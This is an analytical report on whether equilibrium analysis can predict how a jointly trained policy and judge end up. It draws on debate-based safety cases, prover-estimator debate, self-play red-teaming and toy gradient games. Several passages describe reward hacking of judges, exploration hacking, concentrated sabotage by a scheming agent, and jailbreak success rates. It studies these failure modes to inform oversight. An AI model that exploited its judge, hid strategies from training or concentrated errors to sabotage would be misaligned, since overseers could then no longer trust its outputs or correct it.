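# Can equilibrium analysis replace trajectory prediction when a policy and its judge are trained together?

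## The policy, the judge and two ways to predict how they end up

Developers of large language models often finish a model's training with reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, something scores them, and the training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. A short program can score answers to a sum, but no such program exists for essays or advice, so developers use a second model to score those. The model that produces the outputs is the policy, and the model that scores them is the judge, also called a reward model, verifier, critic or grader. In coupled training, developers update both models, and each affects the data or the reward from which the other learns.

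One way to predict the result is to follow the trajectory, the sequence of states that training passes through until developers stop it. For this a forecaster needs the starting weights, the update rules, the order of the data and some way to account for randomness in sampling. The other way is to find the states at which both models would stop changing, and assume that training ends in one of them. Similarly, we can predict that a marble dropped into a bowl will come to rest at the bottom without computing its path. But if the bowl has two hollows, we can't tell which one the marble will end up in without considering its path, and if there is no friction, the marble never comes to rest.

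### How a judge produces reward, and why developers retrain it

A standard reward model gives each output a single number, r. Developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of outputs, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that output a is preferred to output b is the logistic function of r(a) − r(b). A difference of zero means even odds, and a difference of 2 means that a is preferred about 88% of the time. Other judges write their verdicts in words. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier trained to write an analysis of a mathematical proof and then grade it 0, 0.5 or 1. That grade is the main part of the reward for the model that generates the proofs.

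Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm that Shao and colleagues used, updates the policy by comparing several of its outputs for the same prompt. The judge scores each output, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 become roughly 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the top output more probable and the bottom one less probable. Only score differences within the group affect the update, so the policy learns nothing from the scores when the judge gives every output the same one, whether high or low.

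A frozen judge is an estimate fitted to the outputs of earlier models or people, and it is most reliable on similar outputs. Training then searches for answers that score highly, whether because they are better or because the judge overrates them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimization driving the policy toward responses with high predicted reward but without correspondingly high true utility. Because training is a search, the judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to this danger. A judge could be wrong about one output in a thousand and still be wrong about most of what the policy eventually produces.

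Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, recorded such a decline in creative writing. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against a frozen judge of the same size and rated its stories with a larger reference model. The policy's Elo rating, a chess-style score computed from pairwise comparisons, rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that answered at once, but training against the judges that answered at once led to a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The reference model is itself learned, and it agreed with 79% of the preferences inferred from Reddit votes on held-out pairs of human stories, so its ratings are only an indirect measure of what people would think of the policies' writing.

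One partial remedy is an anchor, a penalty that pulls a player back toward a reference. The usual choice is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the initial model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects leave it out.

The other remedy is to retrain the judge. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, argue that a static judge's feedback gets worse as the policy changes, because the policy's outputs drift away from the judge's training data. Shao and colleagues had a further reason for retraining, since better proofs contain subtler errors that a verifier may miss even if it could catch the earlier ones.

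The source of the judge's training data matters a great deal. Mathematicians graded the first proofs for Shao and colleagues. Shi and colleagues use no outside labels in their loop. They treat the updated policy's response as better than the previous policy's response to the same prompt, and use the judge's own scores to filter out doubtful pairs. If the policy's last update exploited the judge, this procedure can label the exploit as an improvement.

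A policy and its judge can be coupled in several ways. In both of these projects, developers alternate, training one model for a whole phase while the other is held fixed. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) also alternates, but resets each model to its base version at every round. The alternation can be much finer. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the policy and then the reward model within each training step, and *RL Tango* interleaves reinforcement learning for a generator and a verifier. With strictly simultaneous updates, both models compute their changes from the same old state, so neither can respond to the other's latest change. A single model can also fill both roles, as in *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where every update to the policy also changes the judge because they share weights. Some proposed safety cases for AI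 rely on debate, in which two policies argue against each other before a judge. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls these policies the proponent and the opponent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) freezes the judge, so the coupling is between the debaters.

### Equilibria and fixed points

The state of training is the policy and the judge together. A fixed point is a state that training updates leave unchanged. It is stable if training returns to it after a small disturbance, and its basin is the set of starting states from which training reaches it.

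A Nash equilibrium is a state in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same. It depends only on the game, meaning the two players and their payoffs, so one can find it without knowing how the players are trained. A fixed point, by contrast, depends on the training algorithm. A global equilibrium rules out gains from changes of any size, while a local one need only rule out gains from small changes. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) calls finding global equilibria unrealistic in games between neural networks. A weaker target is an approximate global equilibrium, where no available change of strategy, however large, would gain either player more than a small amount. The corresponding measure is exploitability, which is how much a player could gain by switching to its best response to the other's current strategy.

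For players who follow their own gradients without limits on their range, every local equilibrium is a fixed point, because all slopes are zero there. The reverse does not hold, as Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, prove with a family of two-number games. One member of the family is

f(u, v) = u² + 2uv + v²/2,

where one player sets u to lower f and the other sets v to raise it. At u = v = 0 both slopes vanish and neither player moves. But the second player could gain by moving: with u held at zero, f equals v²/2, which grows in either direction. So the point is not an equilibrium, even locally. It is nevertheless a stable fixed point under small simultaneous steps. If a disturbance pushes v up, the first player's update pushes u down. A low enough u reverses the slope that v was climbing, and both numbers spiral back to zero.

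Training can also move away from an equilibrium. Suppose both players lower the same cost, u²/2 + 2uv + v²/2. At zero neither can improve alone, so zero is an equilibrium. But the cost drops if u rises while v falls by the same amount, and gradient steps lead away from zero in that direction. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, the starting states from which training converges to such a point have measure zero, so training from a random start will almost surely not converge to it.

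In two-player zero-sum games, this second failure cannot happen at equilibria where each player's payoff is strictly concave in that player's own parameters. But a policy and its judge need not be playing a zero-sum game. The verifier in *RL Tango* earns reward for correct verdicts, which it can do while the generator also succeeds.

Writers on dynamical systems call any resting state an equilibrium, as Mazumdar and colleagues sometimes do. Definitions of "stable" also vary, and the matrix condition in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* would exclude the attracting point of f above. In this report, an equilibrium is always a property of the game, and a point is always called stable if training returns to it after being nudged away.

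The remaining terms describe how training proceeds and where it ends. Cycling means that the policy and judge keep adapting to each other and circle a fixed point without settling on it. Path dependence means that the outcome depends on the starting point, the order of data or chance events during training. The last iterate is the final state, which developers normally ship, while the time average is the average of all states during training. Early stopping means ending training before it has settled, by choice or because the budget runs out. Timescale separation means that one player learns so much faster than the other that it stays near its best response. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a training process with enough resources yields a system with a stated property.

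### A toy game with two numbers

Suppose the policy has one adjustable trait, flattery, and the judge has one adjustable setting, its penalty on flattery. Flattery raises the policy's score because the judge overrates it, while the penalty lowers the score. At one penalty level these effects cancel, and training does not change the amount of flattery. Training the judge on its data raises the penalty when flattery is above a certain level and lowers it when flattery is below that level.

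Let x be the policy's flattery and y the judge's penalty on it, both measured from those resting levels. With x' and y' for their rates of change, the game is

x' = −y

y' = x.

Flattery falls when the penalty is above its resting level, and the penalty rises when flattery is above its own. Both rates of change are zero only at x = 0, y = 0, so this is the only fixed point. It is also an equilibrium of the game the equations describe, in which the policy's updates lower the product xy and the judge's updates raise it. At that point, neither player can change the product by changing only its own number, because the other number is zero.

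Zero flattery on this scale means whatever amount of flattery the judge's data allow, which could be a lot, so a policy at zero is not necessarily honest. Measuring from the fixed point is only a convenience, because shifting the two variables removes any linear terms, as *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) notes.

The same equations appear in research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older form of coupled training in which a generator produces imitation data and a discriminator is trained to distinguish it from real data. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces the generator and discriminator to one parameter each, and the simplest version of its model is exactly this game. The game leaves out noise, anchors and other fixed points.

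### What the prediction has to be about

An alignment-relevant prediction is a claim about how the finished models behave that bears on whether to trust or deploy them. A forecast of every weight would be useless to most people, even if someone could make it. It is more useful to predict whether the released policy is honest, meaning that it reports what its evidence supports even when the judge would score a more pleasing answer higher. In the toy game, this means predicting the value of x at the last step plus the resting level, which is not shown on the scale.

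Another question is whether the policy exploits the judge, which an evaluator can measure by comparing the judge's scores with an independent check. A third question is whether the judge still scores good outputs above bad ones when both come from the current policy. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports on both for Gemma-3-12B, which served as policy and judge on school mathematics problems. In three of five runs with different random seeds, the judge's pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 while the share of correct answers did not change significantly. In those runs, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers at the start and 75% to 82% afterwards. The other two runs did not show this pattern.

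A judge that no longer discriminates can be a sign of success. In the idealized GAN equilibrium that Mescheder and colleagues describe, the generator reproduces the real data exactly, and the discriminator outputs zero everywhere on those data because no difference remains to detect. But a judge that passes every wrong answer also gives equal scores, and equal scores stop the policy from changing if no anchor is pulling on it. Training can come to rest in either state, so showing that it has come to rest does not show which one it has reached.

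### What an equilibrium prediction needs

The argument from equilibrium is that the shipped policy will have some property because the resting state of this training process has it. The argument works only if five conditions hold.

1. The list of fixed points is right. *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026) is an example of the method in use: it treats a generator and a verifier as players in a game with a KL penalty and derives what any local equilibrium must satisfy. A list of equilibria may still be the wrong list. *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)* (2019) gives a toy problem with three local equilibria and one fixed point that is not an equilibrium, and simultaneous gradient descent can converge to any of the four.

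2. Training settles. An equilibrium can exist without gradient descent ever converging to it, a point that *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) makes with the same product game, xy.

3. The forecaster knows which fixed point training reaches, unless all of them share the property in question. The split among the five Gemma runs suggests that chance can decide this. It is only a hint, since the two clean runs might have gone the same way with more steps.

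4. Training runs long enough. Settling is a fact about the limit, and developers have a budget. The story-writing policy of Raychev and colleagues had a frozen judge, but it illustrates the stakes: a developer who stopped at the peak would have shipped a different policy from one who stopped at step 460.

5. The game stays the same. Shao and colleagues replaced human grading of new proofs with a fully automated pipeline in their last two rounds. Their checks found that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgment, so the change may have been small in that case. Even so, the later verifier was learning from labels that other model outputs had produced, and a fixed point calculated for the game with human graders need not be a fixed point of that one.

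## What fixed-point arguments claim about safety

The fullest argument from an equilibrium to the safety of an AI system comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The system here is an agent that does AI research inside an AI company and is somewhat more capable than the people it works for. The paper addresses the danger of sabotage, such as a research paper with invented results. People can't check all of the agent's work, so developers train it through debate. Two AI debaters argue about whether an answer is right, and a model that simulates human judgment picks the winner, which determines the debaters' rewards.

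The case makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly larger bound, ε.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues call this an asymptotic guarantee, meaning an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. This is weaker than a proof that training with enough resources produces an aligned system, because the first claim must still establish that performance was high enough.

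The last two claims depend on how the company uses the agent. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and returns a paper, and then developers reset everything. Debates continue to score its actions, and developers keep retraining it on those scores. Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as the worst possible one and ask how many errors a successful sabotage would take. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors occur independently, roughly one run in ten million will contain ten of them. But a scheming agent could concentrate its errors in a few runs. If one run in a hundred contains a hundred bad actions, more than enough for sabotage, and the others contain none, the average is the same. A low average error rate is therefore not enough to rule out sabotage, so the case also relies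 on isolating the runs from each other and on making each paper pass repeated debates before anyone uses it.

Checking the second claim directly would require knowing the right answers. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with M, a computation too large to run, which expands every argument and counterargument and consults the simulated human judge on every branch. Their argument requires that the agent's answers at equilibrium match slightly perturbed answers from M, and that those perturbed answers be true for most tasks. A mathematical proof could establish the match. Showing that the answers are true is harder, because M inherits any systematic error in human judgment, and a debater could use one word in two senses on different branches without any judge seeing both. Buhl and colleagues give no evidence that small perturbations leave M's answers mostly true.

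### The evidence that training reached the equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues split the first claim into three parts. There must be an efficient pair of debaters in approximate global equilibrium, training must have reached a local equilibrium, and that local equilibrium must be approximately global.

Buhl and colleagues want a proof that the equilibrium exists. Early results about debate assumed that both debaters had unlimited computation, which no real model has. Buhl and colleagues require only that the debater who checks an argument need at most a polynomial factor more computation than the debater who makes it.

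To test for local convergence, they propose checking whether further training brings diminishing returns and whether the outputs look at least roughly reasonable. This is weak evidence when two players are learning at once. In the toy game of flattery and penalty, a pair that circles the fixed point forever averages zero payoff over each lap, the same as at the fixed point, so a smoothed reward curve would be flat in both cases. Reward can also level off at a fixed point that is not an equilibrium.

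Going from a local to a global equilibrium takes three more steps. The first is that ordinary training must be able to find the global equilibrium in a realistic time. The evidence for this is that an algorithm can solve a tabular version of such a game, where every option fits in a table, in linear time. Buhl and colleagues call this evidence weak because debate between language models is not tabular. They add that a model may know something through pattern recognition but need an enormous tree of arguments to defend it.

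The next step in the argument is the claim that exploration hacking is the main thing that could go wrong. A model hacks exploration when it avoids trying a strategy that would earn high reward, so that training never reinforces it. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about. Buhl and colleagues call this claim "mostly a hunch" and leave the evidence for it blank. They also have no good evidence against the more mundane failure of gradient descent getting stuck in a poor local optimum. They set aside gradient hacking, where a model manipulates its own training, by assuming that the system is not extremely superhuman.

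Developers must then show that exploration hacking did not happen. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get robust guarantees of this, and they call it a major gap. Developers could train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, or sample many answers from a trusted model and see whether the best ones beat the agent's. They could also test exploitability by freezing one debater and training its opponent further.

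How much the hunch matters depends on which of these methods works. A direct measurement of missed reward would catch both a stuck optimizer and a scheming model, because it doesn't depend on why the model missed the better strategy. A method that looks inside the model for signs of deliberate avoidance would catch only the scheming model, so relying on it would require the hunch to be right.

Buhl and colleagues expect models to approach equilibrium given enough training time, because training rewards good play. This is a prediction about the trajectory of learning and has to be defended as one. Their safety case states the prediction as a single claim, so critics can see what is missing. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

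### What the theorem about debate assumes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind. The protocol is meant to fix a weakness in earlier forms of recursive debate, in which one debater splits a claim into smaller ones, the opponent picks one to attack, and the process repeats until a person can easily judge what is left.

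Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test to confirm that the number is not prime, so they know that at least one of these claims is false. But finding a false one means finding a factor, which neither debater can do in a reasonable time. The honest debater therefore has to attack an interval at random and will usually lose. This is an obfuscated argument, meaning that both debaters know it contains a flaw but neither can find it.

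In prover-estimator debate, the prover splits its claim into q subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them without having to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this for d levels, and human judgment settles the last one. At each level, the protocol compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with an answer drawn from its new probabilities for the subclaims. The prover gains in proportion to the discrepancy if it named the right direction and loses if it named the wrong one. The estimator's payoff is the negative of the prover's.

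This removes the advantage of obfuscation. In the prime-number example, if one of the q intervals contains the factor, the estimator can assign each a 1/q chance of containing it. The prover can't tell which estimate is far off, so it will probably pick an interval where the estimate is wrong by only 1/q.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium led by the prover, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy and the follower responds to it. An approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than α by changing strategy alone, also meets the Stackelberg condition here because the game is zero-sum. Any other strategy would earn the prover at most α more against the current estimator, and no more than that against an estimator that responds to the change.

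The theorem requires that, for almost every question, one strategy available to the prover answers the main question and every subquestion correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition provability.

It also needs stability, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρδ of being wrong, for some modest ρ. In their example, two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. Overturning the majority takes errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A proof in which every step must hold is much less stable. If it has 100 steps and each fails on a different 1% of occasions, the proof always fails, so ρ is 100. Without stability, a capable estimator can still defeat false arguments, but it can also defeat some true ones.

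The remaining requirement is that the equilibrium be very nearly exact. Each player must be able to gain less than ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees that the prover is right more than 95% of the time, provided that this gain is below 0.01/4096, or about 2.4 millionths, in a game where the final round's reward can be as high as 1. Provability and stability may each fail on at most about 2.4 questions per million. In this example, a flat reward curve would fall far short of showing that the players had reached the required approximate global equilibrium.

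In the proof that a good enough estimator exists, the bound on the estimator's size contains the factor ρ^(2d+2)/ε², which is about 170 billion in this example, and another factor that grows exponentially with q. This is an upper bound, and a trained network might be much smaller. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the estimator by gradient descent using the true answers at every step, and they point out that nobody could run this procedure because computing those answers would take too much computation. So, under their assumptions, they prove the existence part of the safety case's first claim but leave open whether training finds the equilibrium.

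An earlier version of the proof defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers, now co-authors, found the error and fixed it by using the marginal probability of each subclaim. The corrected version appeared in July 2026, more than a year after the safety case.

### A theorem about equilibrium, and a model trained toward it

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, make a much shorter argument and then train real models. In their system, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both an attacker, which rewrites prompts to provoke a bad response, and a defender, which answers them. The judge that labels the results is frozen, so only the two roles are trained together.

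The theorem concerns an idealized game in which an unsafe response scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and refusing is always safe. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one. Suppose the game is at a Nash equilibrium but the defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and bring the score down to −1. Since the attacker can't gain by changing strategy at equilibrium, the score must already be −1. But the defender could then do better by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption. So at equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt, at least according to the judge.

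This proof assumes the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt. Language models usually sample their responses, and for sampled responses the same reasoning shows only that the average score for each prompt is at least zero. If safe responses to a prompt score 1, up to half of the responses could be unsafe without violating that bound.

Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee convergence to one. In their training method, both roles also share the same weights, and each update adds together the changes that would improve each role's objective. The weights stop moving when these changes cancel out, even if each role could still improve on its own objective through a change that would worsen the other's. Weights that have stopped moving therefore don't establish that training has reached a Nash equilibrium.

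In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues scheduled 300 training steps and stopped at 200. As a sign that training moved toward the region the theorem describes, they cite the share of attacks that the defender answers harmlessly, which levels off near 100%. But this measures the defender against the current attacker, and measuring distance from equilibrium would require the best attacker available. A defender trained only on a fixed set of attacks also quickly became almost perfectly harmless by the same measure, which they attribute to overfitting.

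Their tests with outside attacks are more informative. The table gives the attacks' success rates against three Qwen2.5 models before and after training. PAIR refines a single prompt over repeated attempts, and X-Teaming plans an attack across several turns of conversation.

| Model size | PAIR, before | PAIR, after | X-Teaming, before | X-Teaming, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 29.7% | 14.8% | 88% | 62% |
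| 7 billion parameters | 30.5% | 18.5% | 88% | 80% |
| 14 billion parameters | 21.8% | 10.8% | 76% | 66% |

Training clearly helped. On a set of adversarial prompts, the largest model gave harmful responses to 37%, compared with about 50% for a model trained on fixed attacks. But none of these models behaves like the defender in the theorem. The table doesn't measure exploitability exactly, because the multi-turn attacks fall outside the game that the models trained on and other judges scored both kinds of attack. Even so, an attacker who can succeed with one prompt in ten against the best of these models has plenty to gain by changing strategy.

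### When the resting state looks like bad news

A fixed point can also be something to avoid. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study a loop that alternates between two updates. First, developers fit the judge to people's preferences between pairs of the policy's current responses. Then they shift the policy toward the responses that the judge scores highly. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y, and r(y) the judge's score for it. The policy update is

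new p(y) = p(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where β is a positive number that sets the size of the step. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

At a fixed point, the new probability equals the old one. For any response with probability above zero, we can cancel p(y) from both sides, which leaves e^(βr(y)) = Z. Since Z is the same for all responses to the prompt, r(y) must be the same too, so the judge gives an equal score to everything the policy produces. Dong and colleagues call this point degenerate because the judge no longer ranks responses, and they conclude that the loop either keeps moving or settles there.

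The proof is correct, but very different policies can produce equal scores. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and people prefer A 75% of the time. A Bradley–Terry judge learns a score difference of log 3, or about 1.1, and each update multiplies the odds of A by 3^β. The policy approaches always giving A, where scores are equal only because one response is left. A policy that always gives B is also a fixed point, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero, but any nonzero chance of A would grow.

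Dong and colleagues also give an example of three responses whose preferences form a cycle: people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. If the policy gives all three equally often, each wins half of its comparisons on average, so the best-fitting judge scores them equally and the policy does not change. In this case, the scores are equal because people's combined preferences have no overall winner.

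They also ran the loop for ten rounds on synthetic data. The judge's excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts preferences than the best possible predictor, rose over those rounds. Each policy update changes which responses the judge is fitted to next, and nothing in the loop ensures that the judge can represent those responses well. Ten rounds are too few to show where the loop would settle.

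An anchor changes the prediction. Let ref(y) be the initial model's probability for response y, and suppose that the update is

new p(y) ∝ p(y)^(1−a) × ref(y)^a × e^(br(y)),

where ∝ means "proportional to", a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the pull toward the initial model, and b is a positive number that sets the influence of the score. This is the exact result of maximizing the expected score minus two KL penalties, one for moving away from the initial model and one for moving away from the previous policy. At a fixed point, dividing both sides by p(y)^(1−a) leaves p(y)^a proportional to ref(y)^a × e^(br(y)). Taking the a-th root gives

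p(y) ∝ ref(y) × e^(br(y)/a).

Scores now have to be equal only if the policy returns to the initial model. In the example with A and B, suppose the initial model gives each response half of the time and a = b. The policy settles at odds of 3 to 1, giving A 75% of the time, while the judge still scores A higher by 1.1. Halving a moves the resting point to odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. Although the judge and the human preferences are the same as before, one extra term in the update has changed both the resting policy and whether the judge still scores one response above the other.

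Elsewhere in their paper, Dong and colleagues describe direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preferences without a separate judge. They give the policy's implied score for a response y as λ log(p(y)/ref(y)). Solving the anchored fixed point for r gives the same expression plus a constant, with λ = a/b.

Whether the negative result applies to a given project therefore depends on its update rule. The unanchored loop is the closer model for projects that omit the KL penalty, while the anchored loop is closer for those that keep it, as Liu and colleagues did with a small coefficient. Neither model is exact, because real training adjusts network weights using a limited number of sampled responses, and making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others.

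### What these arguments deliver without the path

If every approximate equilibrium of a game has some property, then a system without that property is not at an approximate equilibrium, and some player could still gain. This inference doesn't require knowing how training went. In the idealized game of Liu and colleagues, one prompt that reliably gets an unsafe response proves that the attacker or the defender can still improve, even if the training curves are flat. But failing to find one doesn't prove that neither can improve, since such a prompt may still exist.

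Brown-Cohen and colleagues also offer a way to judge a finished prover from its payoff. They show that for any prover, some estimator within their size bound can hold its average payoff to at most

accuracy / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where accuracy is the probability that the prover's answer is correct and η is a small error term. If the actual estimator is within α of its best response, then a prover with average payoff V must have an accuracy of at least ρ^(d+1) × (V − η − α). With ρ = 4 and d = 5 as before, and with η and α both at 2.4 millionths, a payoff of 0.00023 implies an accuracy of at least 92%. This holds whether or not the prover has finished learning, and it doesn't require stability. It does require evidence that the estimator is playing close to its best, because a dishonest prover can earn a high payoff from a weak opponent.

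Equilibrium analysis can also expose a bad design before a training run. If debaters can win with obfuscated arguments under a debate protocol, more training won't fix the problem, because stronger debaters are more likely to discover them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments appeared in earlier debate experiments. Dong and colleagues prove that the unanchored loop can't settle with a judge that still ranks the policy's responses, so a developer who wants such a judge has to change the update or stop the loop while it is still changing.

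## Whether coupled training settles or cycles

Equilibrium analysis can predict the outcome of training only if training settles. A single model trained on a fixed loss should generally settle, because each small enough gradient step lowers the loss, so the model can't return to a state it has left. When two models each lower their own loss, no single quantity has to fall, because one model's progress can undo the other's. Mazumdar and colleagues point out that gradient learning in games can therefore end in a repeating orbit, which gradient descent on a single loss can't do.

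### A lap of the toy game

In the toy game, the policy's flattery x and the judge's penalty y change as follows:

x' = −y

y' = x.

Suppose training starts at x = 1, y = 0. Flattery is high, so the penalty rises and pushes flattery down. When flattery returns to its resting level, the penalty is at its highest, so flattery keeps falling. The penalty then falls, and once it drops below its resting level, flattery starts to recover. The squared distance from the fixed point, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x), which is zero. The pair therefore moves in a circle forever, completing a lap every 2π, or about 6.3, units of time.

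Real training moves in steps. With simultaneous updates of step size s,

new x = x − sy

new y = y + sx.

Squaring and adding these gives (1 + s²)(x² + y²), so every step multiplies the distance from the fixed point by √(1 + s²). Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain that the distance grows because each step follows the tangent to the circle, which leads outside it.

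With s = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grows by 0.5% per step, or 37% over a lap of about 63 steps. Flattery starts at 1, falls to about −1.17 at step 32 and rises to 1.37 at step 63. The equilibrium prediction is zero at both steps, and it gets worse with more training. After ten laps, the distance is about 23.

Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. At s = 0.025, the growth is about 8% per lap. Developers usually shrink the step size during training, which can stop the growth, but the pair then keeps circling or, if the steps shrink very fast, stops partway around the circle. Any training run stops when its step size goes to zero, so stopping for that reason is not evidence of a fixed point.

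### Taking turns

When the updates alternate, the judge in the toy game responds to the policy's new value:

new x = x − sy

new y = y + s(new x).

When the players take turns updating, x² + y² − sxy stays the same after every step. This confines the pair to an ellipse, so it no longer spirals outward but still doesn't settle. With s = 0.1 and the same start, the distance stays between 0.97 and 1.03. Bailey and colleagues prove a general version for zero-sum games in which each player's payoff is linear in its own strategy. For small enough steps, the strategies stay bounded and keep returning close to earlier states.

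To get this benefit, the second model has to respond to the first model's change. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes training a policy together with a model that writes grading rubrics. At each training step, a third model scores every answer against every rubric, and the system computes both models' rewards from the same scores. The paper describes the updates as sequential, but all the scores come from before either update, so in the toy game's terms this is a simultaneous step.

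Long turns can also make the policy and judge overshoot. In the toy game, the slope that the policy follows doesn't change while the judge is frozen, so five steps of size 0.1 are the same as one of size 0.5. The pair stays bounded with turns of that length, but once each turn reaches 20 steps, each player overshoots by more than the last one did, and the swings grow without limit. A real policy can't flatter without limit, so long turns would more likely make it jump between extremes. This matters for projects that train each model for a whole phase, as Shao and colleagues did with their proof generator and verifier, though a judge that learns from reliable outside labels is less likely to overshoot.

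### Anchors and looking ahead

Now suppose that an anchor of strength k pulls both players toward the fixed point:

x' = −y − kx

y' = x − ky.

In continuous time, any positive k makes the pair spiral inward. With simultaneous steps, the pull must also overcome the outward drift. Each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − sk)² + s², which is below 1 only when

s < 2k/(1 + k²).

Training converges only if the step size s is below about 0.198 for k = 0.1, or about 0.02 for k = 0.01. Even then, convergence can be slow. With s = k = 0.1, the distance to equilibrium halves about every 139 steps, which is more than two laps. Half a lap after the start, flattery is still at −0.86.

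Anchoring only the policy is weaker still, because the pair then settles only if s is less than k. At s = k = 0.1, the drift and the pull cancel, and the pair circles as if it had no anchor.

These calculations assume that the anchor pulls toward the fixed point, which nobody knows in advance. A KL penalty usually pulls toward the initial model. If both anchors pull toward the starting state, x = 1 and y = 0, the resting point moves to

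x = k²/(1 + k²), y = k/(1 + k²).

A stronger anchor makes training settle faster, but it also changes where training settles. With k = 0.1, flattery settles at 0.01, while with k = 1 it settles at 0.5, halfway between the start and the original fixed point.

Each player can also anticipate its opponent's movement. In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, compute their gradients there, and then apply those gradients from their starting points. In the toy game, one such step lands exactly where an anchored step with k = s would, but without moving the resting point. Every step requires a second gradient computation. The optimistic method avoids most of this extra computation by reusing the previous gradient. It replaces the current gradient g with 2g minus the previous one, which extrapolates the opponent's motion. At s = 0.1, it halves the distance to the resting point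 every 137 steps.

The table compares these methods after 300 steps of size 0.1, starting at a distance of 1. The anchors pull toward the fixed point with strength 0.1.

| Method | Distance from the fixed point |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 4.4 |
| Alternating | between 0.97 and 1.03 |
| Simultaneous, policy anchored | between 0.97 and 1.03 |
| Simultaneous, both anchored | 0.22 |
| Extragradient | 0.22 |
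| Optimistic | 0.22 |

All of this assumes exact gradients, but real training estimates them from samples. Suppose each gradient in the game with two anchors has a random error with standard deviation σ. At s = k = 0.1, both numbers then keep fluctuating around zero indefinitely, each with a standard deviation of about σ. Equilibrium analysis can then predict only a region where training will end up. That may be enough if every policy in the region has the property we care about.

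### What theorems prove beyond two numbers

The circles of the toy game are fragile, since anchoring both players removes them in continuous time. Other cycles attract nearby states and survive small changes to the game. Here is an example with the same two numbers:

x' = −y + x(1 − x² − y²)

y' = x + y(1 − x² − y²).

Each player still moves down the slope of its own cost. The policy's cost is xy − x²/2 + x⁴/4 + x²y²/2, and the judge's is similar. Near zero, flattery and the penalty each reinforce themselves, while far from zero, steeply rising costs pull both back. The distance r from zero changes at the rate r(1 − r²), so every start except zero leads to the circle of radius 1. Zero is the only fixed point, but it is not an equilibrium, because each player could lower its cost by moving away. Mazumdar and colleagues report that attracting cycles exist in both general-sum and zero-sum games.

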